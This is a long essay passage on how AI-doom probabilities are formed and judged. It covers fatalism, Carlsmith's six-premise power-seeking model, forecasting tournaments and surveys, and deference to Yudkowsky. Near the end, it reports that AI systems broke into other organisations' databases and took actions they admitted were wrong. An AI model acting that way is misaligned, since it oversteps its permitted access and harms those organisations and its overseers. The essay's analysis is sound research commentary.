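Harms thinks an unconditional p(doom) encourages fatalism. Probabilities suit a spectator, such as someone betting on a match, but they can mislead the players. A probability is a sensible answer for a stranger who wants to know whether you will say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute, but you would do better to ask yourself whether you want to say it. Harms also imagines telling his wife that they have an 8% chance of divorcing within five years. She might take it as a sign that he isn't committed and answer with 14%, which would make him less confident in turn. He thinks company and government leaders do something similar when they predict that their rivals won't slow down, because the rivals will conclude that these leaders don't intend to slow down either.

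Suppose each government will sign the treaty only if it expects the others to. If everyone expects the treaty to fail, it might have a 5% chance of success, and the probability of doom would be about 86%. If everyone expects it to succeed, those figures might be 95% and about 9%. Either forecast would be accurate if everyone believed it, so a forecaster who can influence what governments expect helps determine which one is accurate.

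A low p(doom) can mislead listeners. Some people have told Harms that theirs is low because they expect humanity will obviously slow down when the danger becomes clear. They believe going ahead without slowing down would be extremely dangerous, but anyone who hears only their number will think they see little need for caution. If such numbers reassure enough people, humanity may not slow down.

One reader replied that people can have good probabilities for things they control. The reader was alone and busy typing, with no reason to speak, so the chance of saying "Zimbabwe" was close to zero, and that estimate already accounted for the reader's freedom to say it. Harms agreed, retreating from his claim in *AI Corrigibility Debate* that using probability didn't make sense where people have power. He still objects that someone who states a forecast may forget that it depends on a choice, which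 seems right for at least some people.

Another reader thought people should learn to keep forecasts and choices separate. For example, the captain of a school football team playing professionals should look for clever tactics and try hard to win, but would be foolish to expect victory. This reader considered pessimism about AI a judgement about the evidence and disliked hearing it treated as a character flaw, but conceded that most people confuse forecasts with choices, so forecasts might make bad slogans.

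The most direct reply to Harms is that almost nobody's decisions affect the odds enough to matter. One reader estimated that, for nearly everyone, the difference between their best and worst possible choices changes p(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points. If so, an ordinary person can give an overall figure without accounting for their own decisions. Another person, who had made Harms's argument in conversation, was asked whether they really thought they could personally change the odds by more than a couple of percent, and admitted that this was a good reply.

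It is a good answer to the claim that individuals can't make such forecasts, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would still save 800,000 lives in expectation, and few people will ever have a chance to do more good than that.

Harms responds that people also act as members of companies, movements and countries, which can change the odds much more than one person can. Voters together decide an election, for example, even though a single vote hardly ever does. Some readers made the stronger claim that a person's choice is linked to the choices of everyone who reasons in a similar way, so each of them is in effect choosing for the whole group. Another reader doubted that minds are often similar enough for this to matter. Harms doesn't need the stronger claim, because parliaments and company boards do make decisions as groups.

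The objection about fatalism is stronger when the speaker has more power. A student who puts p(doom) at 73% because she thinks a treaty is unlikely is describing a world she can barely affect. If the president of a country whose signature the treaty needs gives the same figure for the same reason, the president is partly predicting his or her own behaviour. Voters would learn more from hearing that the risk is 90% without the treaty and 5% with it, and could then ask whether the president intends to sign.

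## Whether a doom probability can be well founded

Voters could also ask the president what the 90% was based on. In September 2026, after Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, Amanda Shendruk complained in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that the figure sounded scientific but had no data behind it. Her article also changed "within the next decade" to "by 2030", a much stronger claim.

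The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made the fullest version of her complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that such forecasts may be worthwhile as academic work or useful to a company, but they don't think governments should act on them. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who relies on a forecaster's number therefore has to be able to explain it to those affected by the resulting policy, such as companies barred from releasing their models openly. A forecaster could try to convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory or a record of good judgement, but they think all of these fail for extinction from AI.

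### Frequencies, theories and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a reference class always takes some judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for car accidents, a different choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but none of these indicates how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The harm AI has already done to people doesn't help either. The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems, not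 the future ones people are worried about.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those comparisons rest on uncertain assumptions and don't help estimate whether people could control the result. MIRI's argument for extinction is a theory in the everyday sense, since it gives reasons to expect one outcome over another, but it contains no measurements from which anyone could derive a probability of 95%.

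That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call feelings dressed up as numbers. People trust a forecaster's hunches about elections because she has been right about elections before. If she announced that aliens would land within a year, her record wouldn't persuade anyone, because predicting elections is too different from predicting an alien landing. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is just as unlike anything forecasters have practised on.

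They also argue that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and so does G, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million danger. Suppose the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the forecasters are graded by the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G.

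That number is so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If all the events had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. The main obstacle is the lack of a reference class, because nobody can collect a thousand rare events that resemble extinction from AI.

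Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published doom probabilities are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Logarithmic scoring also infinitely penalises a 0% forecast for something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to lean high. One forecaster has described a similar bias in the arguments. People who find the case for doom absurd usually move on to other work, while those who find it convincing may spend years improving it, so the arguments in favour will be more polished even if they are wrong.

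Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of justifying their numbers. That may be a reasonable rule for a political debate, but it means their list can't show whether estimates are too high or too low overall.

### Deciding without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, they can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase it. The reader also suggested that the chosen policies should help if the risk is high.

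A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do. For example, a government might be considering safety rules that would cost $100 billion and reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and it might value preventing that catastrophe at $100 trillion. The rules are worth the money if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, because a tenth of 1% of $100 trillion is $100 billion. If the government rejects the rules, it is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it has never estimated it.

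The government also doesn't need an exact number. If its advisers say 3% and 12%, they disagree by a factor of four but should recommend the same thing. Their disagreement affects the decision only if some of them give a figure below the threshold, such as 0.4%. Aryeh Englander, whose doctoral research concerns such models, recommends starting with these thresholds in a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter. He thinks most people in policy discussions care about p(doom) because a higher figure would make them accept larger sacrifices to reduce the risk.

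Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a free society should leave people alone until someone proves the danger. This is consistent, but it treats an unproven risk as though it were below every threshold. That is sensible for most dangers, because a society that waits too long can usually recover and change the rules, but it is much harder to defend for extinction. Their argument is stronger against the claim that a particular number, such as 10%, obliges a government to act.

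Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to them in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argued that probabilities make people accountable, since others can check who has been right about AI's progress, and that they work well alongside scenarios and predictions in words. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with her. They also favour forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects, where a good track record would be informative, and they ask forecasters to explain how they reached their numbers, not to stop publishing them.

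Many researchers have taken a position on policy without agreeing on the probability of doom. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

### Multiplying premises

One way to explain a doom probability is to break it into steps. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or persuasion, and that can make plans and understand what power would do for them. He listed six premises about what happens by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all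 the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage, over $1 trillion in all | 65% | 14% |
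| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The estimate could double without a dramatic change in any one probability. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would make the product 10.4%, and hardly anyone could say why 46% is a better answer than 40% to the question about control.

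Soares reviewed the report and thought the answer was far too low. He objected that this method tends to produce small numbers whatever the truth. Yudkowsky had earlier called this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was a 2015 article in which the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican nominee for president. Silver gave Trump, who went on to win the nomination, about a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to about 1.6% overall.

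Such estimates can go wrong in several ways. When people estimate the probability of a later step, they often fail to fully assume that the earlier steps have happened. If Trump had survived the first four stages, Silver would have had good reason to think he had underestimated Trump, and should have given him much more than a 50% chance at the fifth. People are also reluctant to assign a probability as high as 97%, even to a step that is nearly certain, and ten steps at 80% each multiply to only about 11%. Finally, a list of steps describes one path to the outcome, and there may be others.

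Soares has argued that survival is the outcome with many requirements. Somebody has to work out how to align AI, the organisation that builds it has to use that knowledge, and the rest of the world has to be in a state where this is enough. If survival depended on six such things and each had a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival would be 4.7% and p(doom) would be about 95%. A 60% chance is not extreme, and neither are most of Carlsmith's probabilities. His list leads to a p(doom) of about 5% and this one to about 95% mainly because his lists requirements for doom and this one lists requirements for survival.

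Critics of high estimates can reasonably reply that doom may require many things to happen, in which case multiplying their probabilities correctly gives a low estimate. For example, the forecaster who complained about polished arguments said that a large catastrophe and the death of everyone who survives it are separate events, even if people discuss them as one. He felt pressure in his social circle to accept that Soares had refuted Carlsmith's method, when the principled response would have been to give some weight to each possibility. He estimated 40% for the first premise and about 10% for doom.

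Counting steps can't settle this argument for either side, since anyone can split a step in two or merge it with the next. A list like Carlsmith's is more useful for finding where people disagree. Someone who accepts everything in his table but changes the third probability from 40% to 80% gets 10% overall, and can then discuss with him specifically how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power.

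### From 3.38% to 17.42%

In 2025 a blogger who had debated Shapira at a conference published a p(doom) of 3.38%, then raised it to 17.42% a little over a year later. Both posts show the calculations, so readers can judge whether they justify two decimal places.

The blogger estimated the probabilities of claims that would make doom unlikely if they were true, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that a hostile superintelligence would spare people. In 2025 these estimates produced a p(doom) of 37.5%. That seemed far too high to the blogger, who cut it by more than a factor of ten because prophets have often wrongly predicted the end of the world, superforecasters gave low estimates, and people inside governments and AI companies weren't raising the alarm.

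In 2026 the list gave 42.22%. The blogger now rejected the comparison with failed prophets, many of whom had been cranks, and preferred to compare AI with other cases in which leading experts said that their own field might cause extinction. The only other case was nuclear weapons. This is the reference-class problem in practice, since the history of the world hadn't changed in a year but the blogger's choice of comparison had. Insiders had also begun to speak up. Only the superforecasters still counted against doom, and the blogger reduced their weight from 80% to 60%, using their median of 0.88%:

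(0.60 × 0.88%) + (0.40 × 42.22%) = 17.42%

With last year's weight of 80%, the answer would have been 9.1%. The blogger says adjusting the probabilities on a logarithmic scale would have been just as reasonable, and averaging the log odds with the same 60% weight gives 4.9%. The 0.88% also refers to a different event, AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. So the decimals in 17.42% carry no information, and even the choice between 5% and 17% depends on a method the blogger calls largely arbitrary.

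The change over time is just as hard to interpret. The published figure rose by 2.6 bits, while the figure from the list of claims, which reflects the blogger's views about AI, rose by only 0.3 bits. A reader who saw only the published figure would have assumed that alarming new evidence had appeared. But changing a bad method is a good reason to change an estimate, and the blogger published the calculation, which let readers use their own weights.

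### What forecasters and researchers answer

If one person's figure depends so much on method, it might help to ask many people. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to its later report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were superforecasters, who had a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. They made forecasts alone and in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant questions they rewarded people for predicting each other's answers.

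Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament's organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to similar answers, but the groups still disagreed. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter saying 0.25% or less and another quarter saying 12% or more. The organisers reported that few people had changed their minds after months of argument.

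The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. They looked together for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither side moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. When they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would transform the world and how quickly the world can change.

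Surveys reach more people but require less effort from each of them. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. AI Impacts asked other respondents for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, apparently because mentioning a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. But losing control is only one way in which AI advances could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways combined.

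Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart and their co-authors report that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore such surveys, partly because those who reply may differ from those who don't. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys, defended them in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and blamed misunderstandings for people's low opinion of the method. Who answers matters a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked a similar question before hearing the speakers, gave a mean answer of 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and they answered more than two years after the researchers.

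Those surveys are now old, and AI has changed greatly since. The most useful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This is less extreme than extinction and should be more likely. The panel also gave separate answers for a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

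| Asked in | Group | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.1% |
| 2022 | AI experts | 12% |
| 2026 | Experts, if progress is slow | 2% |
| 2026 | Experts, if progress is rapid | 10% |

The newer design avoids a problem with most p(doom) figures by separating the speed of progress from the danger. An expert who held both of the 2026 views and thought the two futures equally likely would put the overall risk at 6%.

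The blogger reports that superforecasters on the same panel gave 2.4% by 2100, close to the tournament's 2.1%. But the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. The superforecasters and experts agree that AI will probably do serious harm, but differ over whether the harm could grow to a global scale.

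In 2023 the institute also found that rewording a question about existential risk changed people's answers by several orders of magnitude, more than the gap between superforecasters and experts.

### What short-range accuracy shows

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and that both easily beat educated members of the public. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology and underestimated AI.

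The superforecasters' mistakes about AI were larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the scores AI systems went on to achieve on three standard tests:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
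| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts gave between two and three and a half times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. If the three tests were independent, someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should now favour the experts by about 17 to 1 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2). But the same improvement in language models raised all three scores, so the tests aren't independent and the right adjustment is much smaller. A later surprise also favours the experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

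More recent forecasts have been too low as well. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had missed by the most, AI experts had expected somewhat slower progress than occurred, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

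The worst miss was also in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them.

These results weaken the case for trusting superforecasters' low estimates of doom. People trust superforecasters because of their record on other subjects, but on AI they have repeatedly underestimated progress. Someone who expects slow progress will also tend to give a low probability of catastrophe this century, because they expect dangerous systems to arrive late or never. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred superforecasters to AI experts because of earlier research in other fields, and that preference also looks less justified than it did in 2024.

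But correcting the mistake about speed doesn't raise the risk to MIRI's numbers. The 2026 panel's figures show roughly how large the correction is. An expert who accepts 2% for a slow future and 10% for a rapid one, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a rapid one, should put the risk at 3.6%. If she then raises the chance of rapid progress to 80%, the risk becomes 8.4%, more than double her first estimate. That change would matter to a government with a threshold of 5%. To reach 95%, she would have to change her mind about what happens after AI becomes powerful, and test scores provide little evidence about that.

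Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would cause no large changes in employment or economic output by now. AI systems can improve much faster than forecasters expect while their effects on society match the forecasts, which makes it harder to infer a catastrophe from benchmark results.

People who expected very fast progress have a better record on speed, though they overshot. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checks its authors' own scenario, AI 2027, in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that to about 75%. This is good evidence that they understand how quickly AI improves, but weaker evidence about whether people will lose control of it, because the dates for the scenario's predictions about that haven't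 arrived. Company leaders were also only slightly too optimistic about speed, and they have continued to build AI. They have obvious reasons to do so, but their example shows that someone can expect rapid progress without accepting Soares's conclusion.

There is some evidence about the danger itself, and it is mixed. The blogger became more pessimistic about AI's motives after systems broke into other organisations' databases and took actions that the systems themselves admitted were wrong. The same incidents made the blogger slightly more hopeful about containment, because they served as warnings that companies and governments took notice of. Many people had feared that AI would go from harmless to unstoppable without any warning.

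Doubt about the arguments should also move extreme estimates towards the middle. If a pessimist's argument implies a 95% chance of doom, but she thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is badly wrong and that the risk would then be only 20%, her overall estimate should be (0.80 × 0.95) + (0.20 × 0.20), or 80%. The proportional change can be much larger for an optimist who says 0.01%. If he allows a 5% chance that he has misunderstood the problem, and would then put the risk at 10%, his overall estimate should be about 0.5%, which is fifty times higher. He can stay at 0.01% only if he is almost certain that he hasn't made a serious mistake, and the recent record of confident forecasts about AI gives him little reason for such certainty.

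AI systems may eventually produce better estimates than people. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how quickly that skill declines as the questions become less familiar. Alexander also lists as an open problem whether AI can make good conditional forecasts, which would include the chance of extinction with and without a treaty.

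## How published numbers spread through a community

Few people have time to work through Carlsmith's six premises or read the forecasting tournament's reports, so most borrow at least part of their estimate from someone else. This is reasonable, but it causes problems when they repeat the number and others mistake it for an independent estimate.

### Counting one source several times

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance of doom, and five friends each tell you 50%. You give all six views equal weight:

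(10 + 5 × 50) / 6 = 43%

Then you learn that all five friends took their figure from the same researcher and that none of them checked her work. You have really heard two opinions, hers and your own:

(10 + 50) / 2 = 30%

The mistake spreads when you tell others your new number. A newcomer who also starts at 10% hears five people say 50% and you say 43%. She averages these with her own view and arrives at 43% too, as does everyone who joins after her. Once 20 people, including you, have done this, the community has 25 members with answers between 43% and 50%. They appear to agree broadly, and nobody can tell that 20 of them started at 10%. If those 20 had averaged their first impressions with the researcher's figure, they would have reached 12%, or 23% if they had given her figure ten times the weight of each of their own.

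Real friends usually fall somewhere between independent thinkers and copies, because some of them will have checked part of the reasoning. A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that n related ones are worth, where r is the correlation between their errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r is 0.5, five friends count as about 1.7 independent opinions, and your average becomes 35%. Even a thousand such friends would count as fewer than two. Nobody knows r for a real community, but the value of additional opinions clearly falls quickly when people learn from each other.

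In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that people were treating each other's forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive as independent, when everything they knew came from perhaps ten people. He expected them to become overconfident, to believe the community had more or less settled the question, and to drift towards their friends' answers without good reason. He thought discussions of p(doom) could have the same problem.

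Clarke then asked forum users whose views on when AI would arrive they relied on most (*Deference on AI timelines*, 2023). The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a well-known forecast. Yudkowsky was in a middle group with Christiano and two others, each named no more than half as often as Cotra. This is evidence against the idea that everyone follows Yudkowsky, at least on dates. But anyone could take the survey, it didn't ask about doom, and respondents may have liked to say they think for themselves. Some of the less famous people named probably also rely on the famous ones.

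One reader of Clarke's 2022 post remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, who had heard it from other smart people, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. Hardly anyone could explain the reasoning. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the listeners were wrong to think that a dozen people had confirmed his claim.

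Laboratory games provide better evidence for the general mechanism. Suppose a jar holds either two red balls and one blue or two blue and one red. Players take turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which colour they think is more common. If the first two players say "red", the third should say "red" even if she draws a blue ball, because she has evidence of two red draws against her one blue. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the group learns nothing from their draws. If the jar is mostly blue, there is still a 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%, chance that the first two players draw red and everyone else follows them to the wrong answer. The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, whom a commenter on Clarke's post quoted, found that such cascades form consistently in the laboratory and that some of them are wrong. Unlike people discussing AI, their players couldn't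 explain their reasons to each other.

### Garfinkel's essay on Yudkowsky's record

In June 2022 the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people were giving Yudkowsky's number too much weight. He was prompted to write by "Death With Dignity", which he thought was having more influence than its arguments justified. Garfinkel took the danger seriously himself, and put existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him and often warns against it. But newcomers might defer to him anyway, so Garfinkel looked at how Yudkowsky's earlier views had turned out.

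| Period | Yudkowsky's view | Garfinkel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology will arrive by 2010 and cause extinction by default | It didn't arrive |
| 2001 | His small team's AI will surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It didn't |
| 2008 | A small team with a few insights and little computing power could build an AI that soon takes over | Progress has needed huge amounts of computing power and data |
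| Early 2010s | The chance of doom is around 50% | The arguments available then had large gaps |
| Mid-2010s | Theorems about rational choice help show that advanced AI will be dangerous | Later critics argued that they show little or nothing about it |

Garfinkel's sixth complaint was that Yudkowsky didn't seem to have publicly taken this mixed record into account. He concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time thinking about AI risk. Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked, said a fuller list would look better for Yudkowsky, and thought there was about an even chance that he would need to correct something.

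Critics objected most to the choice of forecasts. One compared the 1999 forecast to a silly high-school essay, and admitted believing as a teenager that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and he called the forecast about his team's AI "only a guess". Garfinkel answered that few teenagers start an organisation and spend years of their lives on such a prediction, and that this one closely resembled what Yudkowsky was saying about AI in 2022. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky deserved credit for acting on his beliefs. Acting on a forecast shows sincerity, but someone deciding how much weight to give a number needs to know how accurate the forecaster is.

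A forecast stays on a person's record even after they disown it, though it matters whether they learned from it. Garfinkel couldn't find a passage in which Yudkowsky drew lessons from his mistake about nanotechnology. The critic pointed to an easily missed admission in the 2021 essay on biological comparisons, where Yudkowsky describes a "certain teenaged futurist", meaning himself, who named single years instead of giving a range of probabilities.

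The critic still agreed with Yudkowsky about the last three rows of the table, so those are mistakes only to people who already reject his arguments. That leaves two clear misses, both from his early twenties or younger, which are weak evidence about a man in his forties. Garfinkel later conceded that his essay had not done enough to support its main claim, that he had used the first examples that came to mind, and that he might drop the one about rational choice. He still thought the examples suggested a strong bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Testing that would require comparing all of Yudkowsky's forecasts with other people's answers to the same questions, which nobody in the discussion had done.

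Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in MIRI's 2021 dialogues, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought a mixed record was the "price of entry" for anyone breaking new ground, and that most people avoid one by never making a large claim. He advised people to follow Yudkowsky on which ideas to take seriously without adopting his exact probabilities. Garfinkel replied that being original doesn't make someone reliable. The first person to take the Covid lab-leak theory seriously, he argued, isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true, and people are sometimes early because they are too confident. The two positions are compatible, since a reader can look to Yudkowsky for arguments and to a wider group for a probability.

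Garfinkel and Bensinger disagreed more about whether deference explained the reaction to "Death With Dignity". Garfinkel thought it must, because the post contained no important new arguments and he couldn't imagine it having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it. Bensinger pointed out that Yudkowsky had just published hundreds of thousands of words of argument, and that most of the post was about self-deception and ethics. Another commenter replied that people can read the arguments and still rely on Yudkowsky to weigh them, and doubted that many had finished the long dialogues. These are all guesses about other people's reasons. The most direct testimony came from a newcomer who had wondered why so few people challenged such high estimates, and had attributed this to reverence for Yudkowsky.

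The commenters also discussed whether Soares counts as a second opinion. He came to the field much later than Yudkowsky and reportedly has a similar p(doom) for similar reasons. One reader thought his agreement added little, because MIRI would hardly have chosen a director who disagreed. But Soares could have found a flaw in the arguments and apparently didn't, so his agreement seems to be stronger evidence than a repeat of Yudkowsky's estimate, though weaker than an outsider reaching the same estimate for different reasons.

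People in the discussion disagreed about what Yudkowsky's number was. Shah used 99.99%, which he had heard only second-hand. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky's overall figure was less extreme. Someone else put it at around 95%, reasoning that Yudkowsky gives figures like 99.99% only for doom "without miracles", meaning on the assumption that none of his own claims are too pessimistic. Another reader thought Yudkowsky had answered 96–98% in Bensinger's 2021 survey, because one respondent's comment sounded like him. Bensinger replied that the answers were anonymous and that he didn't know who had written the comment. The gap between 95% and 99.99% is nine bits of evidence, so someone who had decided to defer to Yudkowsky would still have had to decide which figure to believe.

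### Giving two numbers

A partial remedy is to report two figures, an independent impression and an all-things-considered belief. An independent impression is what you would believe if you didn't count other people's opinions as evidence, though you can still use any reasons they have given you. An all-things-considered belief also takes into account who agrees and how trustworthy they seem. According to *Independent impression*, an EA Forum entry, Gregory Lewis drew the same distinction using the terms "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

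In the opening example, you could say, "I get 10% from the arguments, and 30% after giving equal weight to one researcher I trust." The newcomer can then treat your 10% as new information and see where the other 20 points came from. *EA Concepts* recommends sharing first impressions in group discussions, even if people have since changed their minds, because everyone learns more from what each person noticed. The adjusted number is still normally the better one to act on. Clarke has a simpler suggestion, which is to say whom you are relying on, or admit that you have no view of your own and don't know whom to trust.

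Harms illustrates the problem with an example in which people guess the number of beans in a jar. An expert is about to write 5,000 when she sees that someone else has written 1,000, so she writes 3,000 instead. Her revised guess may well be better than her first. But anyone who averages the two written numbers gets 2,000, whereas the average of the original guesses was 3,000.

The two kinds of number are far apart in Harms's own case. When he tries to tell a realistic story in which superintelligence goes well, he fails, and in that sense he calls his p(doom) 100%. He wants people to use that figure if they are averaging opinions, although his real estimate is much lower once he allows for his ignorance. It seems better to leave the 100% out of the average, because an independent impression should include a person's own doubts, and someone can fail to think of a good outcome without being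 certain that none exists.

People also find it hard to keep the two numbers apart. One of Clarke's readers warned that a listener may think a technical argument has convinced her when she is using it as an excuse to trust the speaker. She may also have heard only the arguments that her friends thought worth repeating. So her "independent" 10% could reflect a good deal of other people's opinion.

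Ngo worried that people who report only the blended figure look sober and well calibrated, while those who publish their own impressions look overconfident. If everyone trusts the sober people, they will be "deferring to people who are deferring to people", and those who did the original thinking will lose influence. This is a good reason to label each number as an impression or a blended figure, and to be careful about judging Yudkowsky by his tone, since he may be reporting his impressions more often than others do.

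A staff member at 80,000 Hours feared that discounting other people's estimates rewards exaggeration. The staff member finds the arguments of people with high estimates fairly persuasive, but lowers the resulting number because of doubts about their community, and ends up near 5%. Someone who believes 40% and expects listeners to halve it might say 80%, and listeners who notice will start dividing by more than two. Another commenter could see the incentive but hadn't noticed anyone acting on it, and suspected that many people say 5% when they mean only that they can't rule doom out.

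### The number as a badge

Yudkowsky compared p(doom) to an astrological sign, meaning that people use it to say what sort of person they are. A LessWrong user, 1a3orn, complained in the discussion of *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* that people with low estimates often recommend ignoring anyone whose estimate is too high, and vice versa. Shapira, for instance, has talked about whether a guest's answer is in "the galaxy of saneness". A reader objected that sanity depends on how someone arrives at a belief, not on the belief itself.

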